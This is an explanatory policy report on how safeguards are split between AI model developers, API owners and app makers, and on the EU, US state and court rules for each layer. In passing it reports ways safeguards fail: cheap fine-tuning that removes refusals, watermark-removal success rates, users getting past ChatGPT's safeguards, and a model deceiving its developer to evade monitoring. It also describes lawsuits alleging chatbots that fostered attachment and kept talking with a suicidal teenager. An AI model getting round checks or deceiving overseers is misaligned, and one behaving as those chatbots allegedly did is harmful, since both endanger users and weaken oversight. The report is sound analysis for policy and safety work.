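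The API's owner can spread the cost of protection over many apps. If it can provide the same protection to 1,000 such apps for $100,000 a year, the cost is $100 per app per year. The owner also sees attacks on all of them and can use what it learns from one to protect the rest. A shared rule also makes protection more consistent across apps.

These invented figures leave out the harm from false refusals, which can be large when a shared rule is badly written. API owners also have imperfect incentives, because they lose customers when they block too much, while outsiders bear part of the harm when they block too little. In the tests run with FAR.AI, well-known techniques could still break models from two of the four companies, although all four had the money to build good classifiers. Giving control to fewer companies makes good protection cheaper, but it doesn't ensure that they provide it.

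Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause would give app makers a stronger incentive to prevent it, without giving developers more control. But the homework company might go bankrupt before it had paid for a serious injury, and it still couldn't inspect the model's internal signals. The case for a shared safeguard is therefore strong for severe harms that look much the same in every app. It is weaker for things like swearing or fictional violence, where a business can reasonably choose its own standard and most mistakes do little damage.

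### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has far more power as a customer than a homework company does. It has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

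On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use emergency production powers to make it provide the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

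Anthropic had little technical control over what the department did. The California court found that Claude Gov's monitoring, unlike the commercial version's, couldn't block answers. It only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't read. The two remaining bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them with software or directly see whether the department obeyed them.

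Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control of the military belongs to the president and the department, not a technology company, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

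Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His case is strongest on reliability, because the developer has tested the model and knows how it fails. It is less clear that a supplier should decide what surveillance the law ought to permit, though a company can still decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers wrong.

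Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court found no concrete reason to believe the company would sabotage its model, and noted that Anthropic had no access to the model once it was running in a national security system.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to prevent authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

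The majority's concern has some basis, because a developer that can't change a deployed copy still trains the next version. The department could reduce the risk by testing each version and keeping one it trusts, though it would then miss later improvements. The wider concern that AI is unpredictable is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

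The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing the department's demands. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

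Refusing the department both hurt and helped Anthropic. The company had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. According to an April court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Amodei expected the vast majority of customers to be unaffected. He also told employees that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached second place in the app store. A smaller developer that depended on one government contract would find it much harder to refuse.

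The restrictions also apply only to Anthropic's models. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract, and in February he told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If a rival accepts the clause and its model is good enough, the department can use that model for the work Anthropic refused to allow.

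## What duties does European Union law place on each layer?

European Union law assigns duties by what a company does, and only indirectly by layer. Under the AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model must document it, a company that sells a finished AI product is responsible for how the product behaves, and organisations that use the product have some duties too. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services that reach the public, including app stores and search engines. Both laws mostly let companies choose whether to put a safeguard in the weights, the API or the app.

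### Providers, deployers and companies that change a model

Under the AI Act, a provider places a model or system on the market, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an app. In the homework example, the developer is the model's provider, and the homework company is the app's provider because it sells the app under its own name. A school that uses the app in lessons is a deployer, but a fifteen-year-old who uses it at home is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that providers that sell in the EU must comply wherever they are based.

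Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights and the physical infrastructure from attack. The duty to protect infrastructure is the closest the Act comes to regulating data centres, and it falls on the model's provider, not on the company that rents out the chips.

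The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with these two articles. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is useful evidence of compliance, but it isn't conclusive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

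A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24. The ten-example fine-tuning run described earlier would use about 500 million times less than that. Someone can therefore remove a model's refusals without taking on any duties under Articles 53 and 55, although selling the result as a system could bring other duties.

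For systems, the purpose of a change matters more than the amount of computation. The AI Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. If the homework company adapted a general chatbot to grade school exams, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A large developer could include that restriction in its standard terms. The homework company would still have some protection, because another part of Article 25 requires a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help it will provide.

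Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and watch for problems. These duties suit deployers because they are closest to the people affected. For example, a school can notice that an exam-scoring tool marks down pupils who write in a second language, while the model's developer may never see a pupil's work.

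### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but it left most other dates unchanged. The law firm Cooley points out that the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, would still gain its enforcement powers in August 2026.

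| Rule | Main party responsible | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | Providers and deployers | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Model providers | August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | Providers for the first, deployers for the second | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks | System providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
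| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

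*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects to the delay because important safeguards will apply later. It also says the Omnibus weakens or complicates the oversight of fundamental rights and the safeguards for testing AI in real-world conditions. The objection to the delay is especially strong for hiring and credit, because rejected applicants usually can't switch to another app or see how the system reached its result.

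### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the new ban, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, two months after the Grok scandal, and the European Parliament included a similar ban in its own version.

Article 5 now prohibits AI systems that make or alter realistic images, videos or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A second prohibition covers child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by the hotline network INHOPE, explains that AI can produce such material without starting from a photograph of a real child. This prohibition has an exception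 for activities that national law permits, which can include police work and tests of a system's safeguards.

A provider can break either prohibition in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended to make such material. The second applies to general tools, and all of the following have to be true:

1. The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result.
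2. A user can get that result without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the result reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The first condition covers training and architecture, which belong to the infrastructure, and user-facing functionalities, which belong to the interface. Recital 12, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists a similarly wide range of possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse requests to filtering content, restricting use and handling reports. A provider can't excuse itself by pointing to a well-trained model or a warning in the app if the model and app together still produce the images.

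The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Neither sets a numerical threshold. If users made a million prohibited requests a month and a filter stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 1,000 would still succeed. A court might consider that rate good for a general image tool and still expect the provider to act on each reported failure. The article is the binding text, so a provider that relied only on the recital's softer wording would be taking a risk.

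The state-of-the-art standard also rises over time, so a filter that is adequate this year may not be adequate after other companies adopt a better one. This gives companies a reason to keep improving their filters, but makes compliance harder for a small app maker that can't keep up with the research.

*Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), an April brief written before the final text, welcomed the planned ban but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. Recital 12 excludes several such uses, including cartoons, virtual fitting rooms that don't expose intimate parts, and medical images made with the patient's consent. It also excludes improving the contrast of an existing nude photo, as long as the change doesn't expose more of the body.

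The ban's careful wording also excludes much of what happened with Grok. Realistic pictures of a partly undressed adult fall outside the ban if they show no intimate parts and no sexual activity. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover many of the pictures of adults that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted as sexualised, however humiliating they were. A classifier can apply this test more easily than a general rule against degrading pictures, but the test doesn't match the harm very closely.

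### Four cases

The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the answers in some of these cases may change.

The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model alone as a component of a system. A developer that published only the weights of a downloadable image model might therefore argue that it had not released a system. That argument is much weaker if the download includes software that lets people type a request and get a picture. Recital 12 clearly implies that the ban covers some open-source releases, because it mentions them when discussing how a provider should correct misuse. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems also doesn't extend to banned practices.

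If the model produces the images in response to an ordinary request, its developer needs safeguards. The developer's duty is less clear when somebody fine-tunes the safeguards away, because "significant technical modification" could refer to how much the model changes or to how much skill and effort the change takes. If it refers to skill and effort, a modification that takes minutes and costs a few dollars may not be significant, and trained refusals alone would then be a poor defence. Filtering the training data would be stronger evidence of care. If the release of a version altered to undress people amounts to a system, whoever publishes it would be the provider of a system intended for that purpose. The original developer can do little to correct such misuse beyond warning users and publishing a safer version.

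An API's owner has more ways to comply, and less excuse for failing, because it can check every picture and close accounts. Under Recital 12, providers with effective control over a system may also be expected to track misuse and offer ways to report it. Safeguards have to take account of reasonably foreseeable circumvention, which includes known jailbreaks. An API that screens requests and returns finished pictures looks a lot like a system, though its owner could again argue that it supplies only a model, since the AI Act treats an API as one way of supplying a model.

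The maker of an app built on that API is also a provider. The maker of a general photo editor could rely partly on the API owner's filter, but it should test the finished app, because a "remove clothing" button or a suggested prompt could make the prohibited result foreseeable. If the app fails the test and the API's owner won't fix its filter, the app maker can add its own filter or change supplier. Unlike CoSAI's framework, the ban can make both companies responsible for the same failure.

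An app intended for intimate images faces a stricter requirement. It needs a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured. A checkbox confirming that the uploader has permission isn't enough, because the uploader may be lying. The app could contact the person pictured and ask for proof of identity, but it would then hold sensitive data about everyone who agreed.

This ban applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. It probably doesn't cover a store for listing the app, because the app maker has already placed the app on the market and the store mainly passes it on. The store's duties come mostly from the DSA. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want to close this gap by requiring app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

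The ban on using nudification apps applies only to deployers, so it does not cover a teenager who undresses a classmate's photo at home, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. Criminal law has to deal with such cases. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise publishing such images, with some conditions, by June 2027.

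### Marks in the file and labels on the screen

Article 50 gives each layer part of the task of letting people know that something came from AI. According to the Commission's explanation, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, providers add machine-readable marks and deployers inform people who see deepfakes.

| | Machine-readable mark | Visible disclosure |
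|---|---|---|
| Who has to add it | The provider of the system | The deployer who publishes the deepfake |
| Where it is | In the file or text | Beside or on the content |
| Who can notice it | Software with a suitable detector | Anyone looking at the content |
| Main weakness | Editing can remove it | Dishonest people leave it out |

The mark must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Stanciuc reports that the Commission offers two free icons for visible labelling, one for content made entirely by AI and one for human work that AI has altered. Using the icons is optional, but deepfakes must be disclosed. The rules are lighter for clearly artistic or satirical work.

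The labelling duty covers professional use, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on first draft Code of Practice* notes. An advertising agency has to disclose a deepfake of an actor, but a private person who posts one for fun doesn't. A fraudster will ignore the rule. Marks are useful here because a provider adds them automatically, whatever the user intends. A social network that detects a mark can then display a label itself. This works only if every step does:

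share labelled = share marked × share of marks that survive × share of those that the platform detects and labels

A good mark achieves little by itself, as an example with invented rates shows. If 80 per cent of deepfakes start with a mark, 70 per cent of those marks survive and platforms label half of the deepfakes that still have one, only 28 per cent of all deepfakes end up with a label.

### How well marks survive editing

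Marks written into a file's metadata are the least durable, because many websites strip metadata when someone uploads a picture. Watermarks in the picture itself last longer and often survive resizing and compression, but not a determined attempt to remove them. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed 93 to 99 per cent of the watermarks made by one leading method, while older attacks removed no more than 3 per cent. The winning team in a 2024 research competition on removing image watermarks removed 95.7 per cent with little visible damage to the pictures. These results concern particular methods, and newer watermarks may last longer, but it is still unsafe to treat a missing mark as evidence that a picture is real.

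Text has less room to hide a mark. One method uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, then makes the model slightly prefer one half. Ordinary text contains about equal numbers from each half. For a text of *T* tokens, *g* of them from the preferred half, a detector with the key calculates:

z = (g − T/2) ÷ (½√T)

A score of 4 or more occurs by chance in about one text in 30,000. If 150 of 200 tokens come from the preferred half, the score is 7.1 and the mark is obvious. If somebody rewrites the text and the share falls to 55 per cent, the score drops to 1.4. The detector would then need about 1,600 tokens at that share to reach 4.

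Experiments show the same dependence on length. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) found that after people paraphrased watermarked text, a detector needed an average of 800 tokens to recognise it with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. That is about 600 words, which is the length of a news article but longer than a typical social media post or scam message.

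If separate software marks an open-weight model's finished pictures, anybody can run the model without that software and get unmarked pictures. A developer can try to train the mark into the weights, but further training may remove it. Article 50 is therefore most useful for ordinary content from large services, where nobody has tried to hide the content's origin.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services through which people share or find content. All hosting services must give people a way to report illegal content. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the serious risks they create, reduce those risks and pay for independent audits. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

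On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these very large services. Such services normally have four months to comply, which would give OpenAI until the end of December. OpenAI has to assess risks that include harm to minors, so the age estimates and parental alerts that Common Sense Media found unreliable are likely to matter in that assessment. The designation covers ChatGPT but not OpenAI's models, so the homework app stays outside it even if it uses the same model through the API.

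Under the Omnibus, the Commission enforces the AI Act as well as the DSA when an AI system is a very large platform or search engine, or part of one. The DSA's assessments and audits come first, but the AI Office can still investigate afterwards.

The Commission opened its case against X over Grok in January 2026 under the DSA because the new ban did not yet exist. The central issue is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it added Grok's features. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists three other regulators with formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, including Ireland's data protection authority. The DSA fits the two routes on X better than it fits Grok's own website and app, which face the strictest duties only if they are very large services themselves or the Commission treats them as part of X.

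On 2 December, the Commission used the DSA to request information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which help people find nudification apps. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced the requests, which require the companies to explain how they assessed the risk and what they do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission is not accusing the companies of wrongdoing, but their answers can lead to a formal investigation. The requests give the Commission some influence over the store in the fourth case, where the new ban has little direct effect.

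### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports on an audit by Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, which found that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries. According to *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), nine of the ten most popular sites were accessible. The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed some of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment. The only safeguard they found was a box for confirming consent.

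The woman in the test picture did not exist, so undressing her did not itself produce an image of an identifiable person. But the sites apparently had no way to tell that she wasn't real, so the test is still good evidence that safeguards were missing. The test covered only the first day, before authorities had time to complete a case.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the nudification sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over 6 million from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, compared a ban that nobody enforces to "a speed limit without speed cameras". A press release from her party, the Grüne (2026), adds that Austria had still not named an authority to enforce the ban. Ireland's AI Office, which has to deal with many of the largest technology companies, was five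 months old.

These gaps matter because the Omnibus divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises most systems whose model and app come from the same company or group, such as ChatGPT. A national authority generally supervises a small nudification site built on somebody else's open-weight model. The newest and smallest regulators are therefore often responsible for the sites with the fewest safeguards.

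The maximum fine is also less of a threat to such sites than headlines suggest. Large companies risk €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, and might treat that as a business cost unless the authorities also took the service off the market.

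Critics who blame enforcement can point to January, before the ban, when a Commission spokesman had already called Grok's sexual output with childlike images illegal, according to European Newsroom. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls for the Commission to act faster and impose substantial fines on platforms that neglect their duties. That criticism is persuasive for X, a very large platform with an office in the EU, because the Commission could already investigate and fine it under existing law.

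That argument is less persuasive for small sites abroad. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They argue that the older rules apply only after the harm, depend on victims to find and report the images, and place the strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites. In principle, the new ban fixes the first problem, because an authority can act against the tool before anyone uses it on a particular victim.

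The one site in the audit that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. A single case proves little, but an EU authority can more easily reach a company inside the EU than one that hides its owners and operates from elsewhere. For the other sites, it may be more practical to target the search engines that list them and the companies that process their payments. Shultz and colleagues would require search engines to drop every result for a site once authorities have seized its domain, but an authority would still have to seize the domain first.

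## What duties do other countries' laws and courts place on each layer?

Outside the EU, most laws on AI safeguards each bind one kind of company. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans for their models, and other state laws cover companion chatbots, operating systems and app stores. British and Australian regulators deal mainly with the services people use, while China's draft export rules deal with the models. US courts can examine any layer, because someone who sues over an injury can blame the training, the app or both.

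| US state law | Who it binds | What brings a company under it | Maximum penalty | Where the company has to act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Model developers | More than 10^26 training operations, and for most duties revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | Training, weights and API | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Model developers | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Training, weights and API | Starts 1 January 2027 |
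| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Offering a chatbot that can keep up a relationship with a user | $1,000 per violation, or the actual damage if higher | The app | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1043 | Operating systems, app stores and app developers | Running an operating system or app store, or offering apps through one | $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if intentional | Device settings and the app | Starts 1 January 2027 |
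| Texas SB 2420 | App stores and app developers | Serving users in Texas | $10,000 per violation | The store | A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, and Texas appealed |

### Developers of the largest models

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would exceed both.

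California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

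SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, but doesn't tell them which safeguards to include. A company that promises a classifier for biological weapons and then switches it off can be fined. It can avoid the fine by weakening the promise first, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to drop a safeguard quietly.

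Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. For them, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so they may worry more about bad publicity than about a single fine.

A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the weights for months. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

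New York's RAISE Act used to be stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original required a yearly independent audit and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops both provisions and copies most of California's framework duties.

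New York still goes further than California in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and help fund it. The office can write further rules, so the duties may grow without a new law.

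Illinois has since adopted the audit requirement that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July, and ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that it requires large AI companies to have risk frameworks and annual independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company runs the safeguards it describes, which the public can't do by reading the framework.

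### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

No federal law had displaced these state laws by early December 2026. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law.

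Congress has considered several drafts of AI legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would override state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws. But it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Those rules would be much stronger than SB 53, which doesn't require permission to release anything. Federal law could therefore replace state law without weakening the rules, although a safety group criticized the June draft for doing too little.

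Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard may follow.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract like the one the Defense Department demanded from Anthropic might therefore override part of a developer's framework.

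### Companion chatbots

SB 243 applies to the company that offers a companion chatbot to users in California, regardless of who made the model. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that only handle customer service, as well as many game characters and voice assistants.

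Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and it must include referring users in danger to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images for these users. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

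Most of these duties belong in the interface, where the operator controls timing and what appears on screen. The operator can use a model that already handles crises well but remains responsible if the model misses one, which is another reason to show a fixed helpline card.

California's three-hour reminder may be as easy to implement badly as ChatGPT's break reminders were. The law refers to "continuing" interactions but leaves unclear whether a new chat restarts the three-hour count. If it does, a teenager who keeps opening new chats could talk to a companion all evening without seeing a reminder.

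People injured by a violation can sue without waiting for the state to act. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It also requires crisis referrals and, for users of all ages, a reminder every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

### Operating systems and app stores

AB 1043 is meant to settle how a chatbot operator would know that a user is a child, which SB 243 leaves open. From January 2027, the operating system must ask for the user's age during device setup. It then sends apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. App developers must request this signal, and the law treats a developer who receives it as knowing the user's age range. The operator of a companion app that receives the signal "13 to 15" therefore can no longer avoid SB 243's duties for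 minors by claiming not to know the user was a minor.

The law doesn't require proof of age, so a child can still lie or borrow an adult's device. But a parent who sets up a phone only has to enter the child's age once, which is much less work than adjusting every app.

Texas took a stricter approach with SB 2420, which requires app stores to verify the age of every account holder in the state and to get a parent's consent each time a minor downloads an app. On 23 December 2025, nine days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it with a preliminary injunction because it probably violated the First Amendment. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could enter or buy a book. Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws.

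The ruling shows that the breadth that makes deep safeguards effective can also make them harder to defend in an American court. An app store checks everyone who wants any app, including adults and teenagers who want a newspaper or a weather forecast. A rule for companion chatbots restricts much less speech and is easier to connect to a particular harm. AB 1043 probably has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than the Texas law because it requires neither identity documents nor a parent's permission for each download, but it provides weaker protection.

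### Lawsuits over a chatbot's design

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects in what they sell. A product has a design defect if, for example, its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Product liability law can affect AI safeguards without any new statute, because a missing safeguard may be the defect.

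Software companies commonly argue in their defence that software is a service or a set of ideas rather than a product, or that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested both arguments. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbots.

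In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case continue. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to rule that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

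The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, and OpenAI makes both the model and the app.

| Alleged defect | Case | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that included sexual and abusive material | Garcia | Training |
| Chatbots that imitate human mannerisms | Garcia | Training and app |
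| No proper age check, and no good way to report harmful conversations | Garcia | App |
| A model that tended to agree with the user and encourage attachment | Raine | Training |
| Rules that told the model to keep talking when a user mentioned suicide | Raine | Training |
| Memory of personal details that deepened the relationship | Raine | App |
| Monitoring that flagged messages without stopping the conversation | Raine | OpenAI's servers |

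According to the Raine complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If that is right, the classifier detected the danger, and OpenAI's failure was not connecting the classifier to anything that would help him. Better training might have changed ChatGPT's answers, but an automatic pause or a referral to a human reviewer would not have depended on those answers.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Product liability law weakens the second argument, because manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. A company that knows users get past its model's refusals would have trouble arguing that it could not foresee a teenager doing so. OpenAI can still dispute whether its design caused the death.

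California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was responsible.

Lawsuits can also change products before a judgment. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. But a settlement doesn't bind other companies, and lawsuits begin only after someone has been hurt.

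### When one company makes the model and another the app

The Raine family can blame OpenAI whether the defect was in training, monitoring or the app. If the model and the app come from different companies, a family has to work out which to sue, and each company can blame the other.

Garcia's case against Google suggests how this might work. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model behind Character.AI, and Conway let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the injury. It can also be liable if it played a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product and this made the product defective.

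Suppose the homework company builds a study companion for children on a large developer's API, and the companion encourages a child to stop eating. If the model gives that advice in many apps, the family can argue that the model was a defective component. If the model gives it only when the homework company's system prompt tells it always to support the user's goals, the defect is in the app. The developer might still share liability if its engineers helped write the prompt, but probably not if it only sold access.

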